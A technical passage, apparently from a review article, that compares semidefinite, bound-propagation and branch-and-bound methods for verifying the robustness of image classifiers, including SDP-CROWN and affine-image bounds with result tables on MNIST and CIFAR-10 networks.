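For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes the identity function, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP gives 2 because the program allows both units to have slope 1 at the same time. The verification relaxation for the interval from −ε to ε bounds the output by exactly ε, since its constraints link each unit's output to the actual input.

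The gap can be large on real networks. For the smallest MNIST network, Wang and colleagues sampled 500,000 random inputs and found no gradient with norm above 1.57, while LipSDP's upper bound is 4.82. Random sampling can miss the steepest point, so the true constant could lie anywhere between the two. A constant of 4.82 would allow an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 to shift a single class score by up to 13.5. Fazlyab and colleagues found smaller constants in networks trained adversarially or against an LP bound than in networks trained normally, so global bounds are likely to be weakest on normally trained networks.

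As a compromise, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) bounds the constant over a ball around one input. The algorithm narrows each unit's range of slopes layer by layer. A unit that stays on throughout the ball has slope 1, and one that stays off has slope 0. Xu and Sivaranjani report that for very small balls the bound approaches the norm of the network's derivative at the centre, which is the smallest value any valid bound could have. In the example x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a ball that excludes zero gives the exact constant of 1. The verifier has to repeat the calculation for every image, but one calculation still covers all the classes.

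## Comparison with bound propagation and branch and bound

Since about 2021, verifiers that combine fast linear bounds with case splitting have proved about as many images robust as semidefinite programming, or more, in a small fraction of the time for image classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations. These verifiers do badly on most networks under ℓ2 perturbations. The strongest recent methods add information from the semidefinite relaxation to the linear bounds without solving a semidefinite program.

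### Linear bounds and case splitting

CROWN, the bound-propagation method that supplies SDP-FO's starting intervals, can also bound the specification. It works back from φ to the input, replacing each unstable ReLU with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so α-CROWN adjusts the slopes with gradient steps to tighten the bound. Like SDP-FO, α-CROWN searches a dual problem in which every point gives a valid bound, but its dual is that of the LP relaxation.

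α-CROWN's steps take far less computation than SDP-FO's. Chiu and colleagues ran α-CROWN for 300 steps in their tests, and each step needs about one backward pass for the final bound. A full SDP-FO run on CIFAR-10 takes 150,000 steps with 100 Lanczos steps each, or 15 million Hessian-vector products. α-CROWN also has to compute intervals for the hidden units, but the difference is still very large.

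Branch and bound makes up for the looser relaxation. The verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off. The unit is linear in both cases, so its relaxation error disappears. If the bound for a case is still above zero, the verifier splits another unit. It has proved the specification once every case has a bound of at most zero.

In the earlier example with z₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) and z₂ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), the LP bound on z₁ + z₂ is 3ε, the SDP bound is 2.41ε, and the true maximum is 2ε. Branch and bound starts by splitting the first unit. If it is off, the sum is just z₂, which is at most 2ε. If it is on, the LP bound is still 3ε, so the verifier splits the second unit. The sum is then 2a₁ if both units are on and a₁ + a₂ if only the first is on, and both are at most 2ε. These three cases give the exact maximum, while the SDP bound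 stays at 2.41ε however long its solver runs.

Plain CROWN generally handles these cases poorly because it ignores the condition that defines each case. *Beta-CROWN* adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for every split. Suppose a case requires a₁ ≤ a₂, and propagating back to the input gives the linear function a₁ − ½a₂. Its maximum over the whole box is 1.5ε. Adding β(a₂ − a₁), which is never negative in this case, with β = 1 gives ½a₂, whose maximum over the box is ½ε. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and the verifier optimises β and α together. If it also optimises the intervals of the hidden units, the bound can be tighter than that of an LP solver with fixed intervals.

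The number of cases can double with every split, so branch and bound is practical only if few splits are enough. GPUs help by bounding many cases at once, and heuristics help by choosing the unit whose split should improve the bound most. A verifier that runs out of time can still return the worst bound among its open cases, which is a valid incomplete result.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, add cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real activation vector satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. In the two-ReLU example,

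z₁ + z₂ ≤ a₁ + ε

is one. The LP's own constraints give only a₁ + 2ε, so this cut lowers the bound from 3ε to 2ε without any split. Cuts can involve units from any layers, as well as the on-off variables of the mixed-integer formulation. The method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier and carries it through the backward pass.

GCP-CROWN generates cuts on the CPU, using a mixed-integer solver with branching turned off, while the GPU runs branch and bound. Zhang and colleagues report that it was the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, averaging under five seconds per instance. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the winner of the 2021 verification competition. BICCOS, a later verifier, also derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

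### SDP-FO's networks under ℓ∞ perturbations

*Beta-CROWN* compares its verifier with SDP-FO and reports consistently higher verified accuracy in about a thousandth of the time. The paper estimates that SDP-FO needs 27 GPU-hours per image, and a thousandth of that is roughly 100 seconds.

The comparison has weaknesses, since it reuses the published SDP-FO accuracies and assumes the maximum running time for every wrong class. By the earlier estimate for CNN-A-Mix, checking the classes in a sensible order would cut SDP-FO's work by a factor of about 2.4, but the gap in running time would still be a factor of about 400. The time estimate is for 200 images, while SDP-FO's accuracies come from 500. With 200 images, the sampling error is up to seven points, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

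Chiu and Zhang independently tested α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, on a network that appears to be MLP-Adv-B. The tool matched SDP-FO's accuracy and was hundreds of times faster.

On the normally trained and LP-trained networks in the same tests, the low-rank solver for the semidefinite relaxation still proved slightly more images robust, but it usually took much longer.

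A tighter relaxation does worse than branch and bound in this comparison because its relaxation gap is fixed. Running SDP-FO longer brings its bound closer to the optimum of the relaxation but never past it. Branch and bound starts from a much worse bound but can keep improving it. It does better when the remaining gap is small enough to close with the number of splits the time allows.

### Why linear bounds are loose under ℓ2 perturbations

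The comparison changes when the allowed perturbations form an ℓ2 ball. The lines CROWN uses to bound each unit depend on a separate interval for that unit, so CROWN in effect replaces a ball of possible inputs to a layer with the box around it. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.

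If the inputs y of 100 ReLU units lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero, the sum of their outputs is at most 10, which it reaches when every input is 0.1. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], so CROWN's upper line for each unit is ½yᵢ + ½. These lines add up to ½Σyᵢ + 50. Since ½Σyᵢ is at most 5 on the ball, CROWN's bound is 55.

Splitting is slow to repair this because all 100 units contribute equally and each split fixes only one. The results below show the effect on real networks.

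### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues keep the backward pass and the slopes, and change only the constant. In the example, SDP-CROWN replaces the 50 with 5, giving an exact bound of 10.

The general statement covers one layer. Let c be the coefficients of the ReLU outputs at some point in the backward pass, and let the layer's inputs y lie within distance ρ of a centre ŷ. For any slopes g and any κ > 0,

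cᵀReLU(y) ≤ gᵀy + ½[κ(ρ² − ‖ŷ‖²) + (1/κ)Σᵢmᵢ²], where mᵢ = max(cᵢ − gᵢ + κŷᵢ, gᵢ − κŷᵢ, 0).

The multiplier κ on the condition ‖y − ŷ‖² ≤ ρ² is the only new variable for the layer. A full semidefinite relaxation would have about n² variables for a layer of n units.

A short proof needs no matrices:

1. Inside the ball, ½κ(ρ² − ‖y − ŷ‖²) is non-negative, so adding it to cᵀReLU(y) − gᵀy gives an upper bound.
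2. The squared distance is a sum over units, so the result is a constant plus a separate function of each yᵢ.
3. If yᵢ = u ≥ 0, that function is (cᵢ − gᵢ + κŷᵢ)u − ½κu². If yᵢ = −v ≤ 0, it is (gᵢ − κŷᵢ)v − ½κv².
4. The largest value of pu − ½κu² over u ≥ 0 is max(p, 0)²/(2κ). Taking the larger of the two cases gives mᵢ²/(2κ).

Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from the semidefinite relaxation of the same one-layer problem. Its dual has two 2 × 2 matrices per unit. A 2 × 2 matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries and determinant are non-negative, so the conditions can be solved by hand.

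In SDP-FO, the multipliers on the ReLU conditions multiply the weights, which link the activations of neighbouring layers, so the matrix condition involves the whole network. In SDP-CROWN, the only quadratic term is −½κ‖y‖², which is diagonal, and the weights enter only through the linear backward pass. SDP-CROWN therefore needs no eigenvalue computation, so it has no Lanczos estimate to correct and no full eigendecomposition at the end. However, its bound loses the quadratic links between layers, so it is generally looser than the full relaxation.

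When the centre is zero, the best κ has a closed form, and the constant becomes ρ times the Euclidean length of the vector with entries max(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). With CROWN's slopes, the constant in CROWN's bound is ρ times the sum of the same entries. The sum equals the length when only one entry is non-zero, and is at most √n times the length, which happens when all entries are equal, as in the example. The theorem of Chiu and colleagues therefore supports an improvement of at most √n, although they write at one point that it is at least √n. They also prove that, for a zero centre and given slopes, no smaller constant is valid on the ball.

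The guarantee does not extend to other centres, where SDP-CROWN can be looser than CROWN. For example, a single unit with input between 1 and 3 has ŷ = 2 and ρ = 1. The unit is always on, so CROWN gives the exact line y. With the same slope, the best κ is ¼, and SDP-CROWN adds an unnecessary constant of 0.125. An extension in the paper's appendix fixes this by using one more multiplier per unit to account for the interval.

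The method also needs a ball for the inputs of every hidden layer. The simplest choice centres each ball on the clean image's activations and multiplies the input radius by the spectral norm of each preceding weight matrix. The radius therefore depends on a product of norms, which is often loose. The printed formula for the centre leaves out the ReLUs between layers, and taken literally it can give a ball that misses the true activations.

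### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues retrained every network with a penalty on its spectral norms to keep the balls small. Their CNN-A and CNN-B have the same architectures as SDP-FO's networks but different weights. They tested 200 images per network on one V100 GPU and gave the branching verifiers 300 seconds per image. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent and average time per image. "Best branching" is the best result among β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. The activation counts include pixels and output scores.

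| Network, ℓ2 radius | Activations | PGD | Product of norms | α-CROWN | Best branching | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST, 1.0 | 994 | 54 | 29 | 1.5 | 41 (173 s) | 32.5 (2.5 s) |
| ConvSmall, MNIST, 0.3 | 5,598 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 19.5 (248 s) | 81.5 (12 s) |
| ConvLarge, MNIST, 0.3 | 48,858 | 84 | 77 | 0 | 0 (304 s) | 79.5 (88 s) |
| CNN-A, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 9,326 | 55.5 | 39 | 7.5 | 20 (201 s) | 49 (12 s) |
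| CNN-B, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | about 20,000 | 59.5 | 33 | 0 | 3 (193 s) | 49.5 (16 s) |
| CNN-C, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 5,650 | 47 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 36 (101 s) | 42.5 (10 s) |
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 7,934 | 52.5 | 33 | 6 | 18 (220 s) | 43.5 (9 s) |
| ConvDeep, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 9,838 | 50.5 | 39.5 | 22.5 | 31.5 (133 s) | 46 (25 s) |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65,546 | 72.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 6 (282 s) | 63.5 (73 s) |

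(The paper lists 15,876 activations for CNN-B, which does not fit its fully connected layer with 8,192 inputs.)

On the eight convolutional networks, SDP-CROWN's verified accuracy is 3 to 10 percentage points below PGD accuracy. The largest of these networks has three times as many activations as any network SDP-FO was run on. The branching verifiers verify few inputs, and the product-of-norms bound beats them on all eight networks while taking about a second for the whole test set. Branching beats SDP-CROWN only on the small fully connected network, by 8.5 points. The low-rank semidefinite solver beat both on that network but took far longer.

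LipSDP, the semidefinite bound on the Lipschitz constant, gained at most two points over the product of norms on the networks where it finished. This is unsurprising because training had already reduced the product to about 1 on most of these networks.

These results are weak evidence about verification-agnostic networks, because the training penalty makes the networks easier for the tested method to verify. The penalty also lowers clean accuracy. The MNIST network with two hidden layers classifies 79% of clean images correctly, and CNN-A classifies 62%, compared with 74.2% for SDP-FO's CNN-A-Mix.

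### Affine-image bounds for ordinary networks

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, study networks trained without the penalty, two of which appear to be SDP-FO's own CIFAR-10 networks. One of those two, CNN-A-Adv, has a product of norms of 632. By that bound, an ℓ2 perturbation of 32/255 could move the network's output by as much as 79, so the balls in the later layers are almost useless.

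Multiplying a ball by a weight matrix W stretches it into a tilted ellipsoid, which may be very thin in some directions. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, and both can be much too wide. The new affine-image version instead keeps the condition that y = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. For the first layer, this condition describes the possible values of y exactly.

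With this condition the eigenvalue returns. Write ReLU(y) = ½(y + r), where r = |y|, and put a multiplier λⱼ on each condition rⱼ² ≤ yⱼ². The Lagrangian then contains ½Σλⱼyⱼ², which grows without limit as x grows. The limit on x must cancel it, and its multiplier σ is large enough exactly when

σI − DWᵀΛWD has no negative eigenvalue,

where D and Λ are the diagonal matrices of the ellipsoid's half-axes and of the multipliers. The bound contains the term ½σ, so the best choice is the largest eigenvalue of DWᵀΛWD. SDP-CROWN amounts to replacing this eigenvalue with the squared spectral norm of WD times the largest λⱼ.

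SDP-FO would estimate the eigenvalue with Lanczos, whereas Chiu and colleagues use scaled diagonal dominance, as Dvijotham and colleagues did in 2019. They multiply the absolute value of each entry by its column's scaling factor, sum each row, divide each sum by that row's scaling factor, and take the largest result as σ. Because σ is never below the largest eigenvalue, every positive scaling gives a valid bound, and the final check that SDP-FO needs is unnecessary. By a classical theorem on non-negative matrices, σ under the best scaling equals the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute values, so it exceeds the original matrix's largest eigenvalue only because of entries of opposite sign.

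Convolutions keep the matrix sparse because two inputs interact only if some filter covers both. With the 4 × 4 filters of CNN-A, each of the 3,072 inputs interacts with at most 147. The program optimises the multipliers, the scaling and the slopes g together, whereas SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN. In the tests on ordinary networks, the verifier applies the affine-image condition only at the first layer.

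The bound also works inside branch and bound. Each case starts from the multipliers of its parent case, and the verifier fixes the affine-image multipliers after the first problem, so it computes the most computationally intensive term only once. The table gives the results on RTX 4090 GPUs, with a 150-second limit for the branching verifiers.

| Network, ℓ2 radius | PGD | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
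|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-small, MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 98 | 30.5 (112 s) | 42 (8 s) | 69 (10 s) | 86.5 (27 s) |
| CNN-small, MNIST, adversarial, 0.25 | 98.5 | 3.5 (147 s) | 33 (8 s) | 90.5 (4 s) | 96.5 (7 s) |
| CNN-small, CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 75.5 | 25 (104 s) | 34.5 (7 s) | 51.5 (21 s) | 61.5 (40 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 63.5 | 13.5 (123 s) | 9 (8 s) | 39.5 (25 s) | 49 (49 s) |
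| CNN-A-Adv4, CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 53 | 13.5 (116 s) | 14.5 (7 s) | 37.5 (21 s) | 42 (43 s) |

β-CROWN came within one point of BICCOS on all five, and the product of norms proved nothing. SDP-CROWN lost most of its advantage on these networks and fell below BICCOS on CNN-A-Adv. The affine-image bound with branching proved 77% of the images that survived the attack on that network, and 98% on the adversarially trained MNIST network. On all nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, it came within 2 points of PGD accuracy.

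### Norms, hardware and time limits

These figures cannot be compared directly with SDP-FO's accuracies, because the two sets of allowed perturbations differ and neither contains the other. An ℓ2 radius of 32/255 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 32/255, which is 16 times SDP-FO's ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. But an ℓ∞ attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.43, about 3.5 times the ℓ2 radius. SDP-FO could handle an ℓ2 ball with one extra quadratic constraint, but there appears to be no published run on these problems, and the 2026 comparison includes no semidefinite solver.

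It is also unclear whether semidefinite information would help a branching verifier under ℓ∞ perturbations. Chiu and colleagues extend their theorem to that case, but their experiments cover only ℓ2. In the extension, the largest row value becomes a sum over all inputs, much like the term ½Σκᵢ in SDP-FO's objective.

Running times depend heavily on the setup. On the MNIST network with two hidden layers, β-CROWN verified 36% of images in an average of 302 seconds in the 2025 tests, and 39% in an average of 49 seconds in the 2026 tests, which used newer GPUs and half the time limit. Since times for the same method and network differed sixfold, running times from different papers are evidence about the algorithms only when they differ by much more than that, as SDP-FO's hours and the branching verifiers' minutes do.

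On a network with hundreds of unstable units and a loose starting bound, giving the branching verifiers more time would probably change little. SDP-FO could use up to 27 hours per image, about 650 times their limit of 150 seconds. But if every additional split doubles the number of cases, 650 times the computation allows only about nine more levels of splitting. A tighter starting bound helps more, which fits the gains from combining the affine-image bound with branching.

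The low-rank solver's lead on the small MNIST network is less certain than it looks. Chiu and colleagues report 54% PGD accuracy and 53% verified accuracy for the low-rank solver. The 2026 paper reports only 50.5% PGD accuracy for what it describes as the same network and radius. Three other methods have identical accuracies in both papers, so both probably used the same 200 images. If so, either the solver certified at least five images that the later attack broke, or the two tests allowed different inputs. The original low-rank solver kept pixels within the valid brightness range, and an attack without that limit could succeed more often. Neither paper comments on the difference.

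Quadratic specifications are the least explored part of the comparison. Papers on branching verifiers focus on linear functions of the output. Nobody seems to have run linear bounds on SDP-FO's autoencoder, with or without branching, so SDP-FO's result there has no serious competitor yet.
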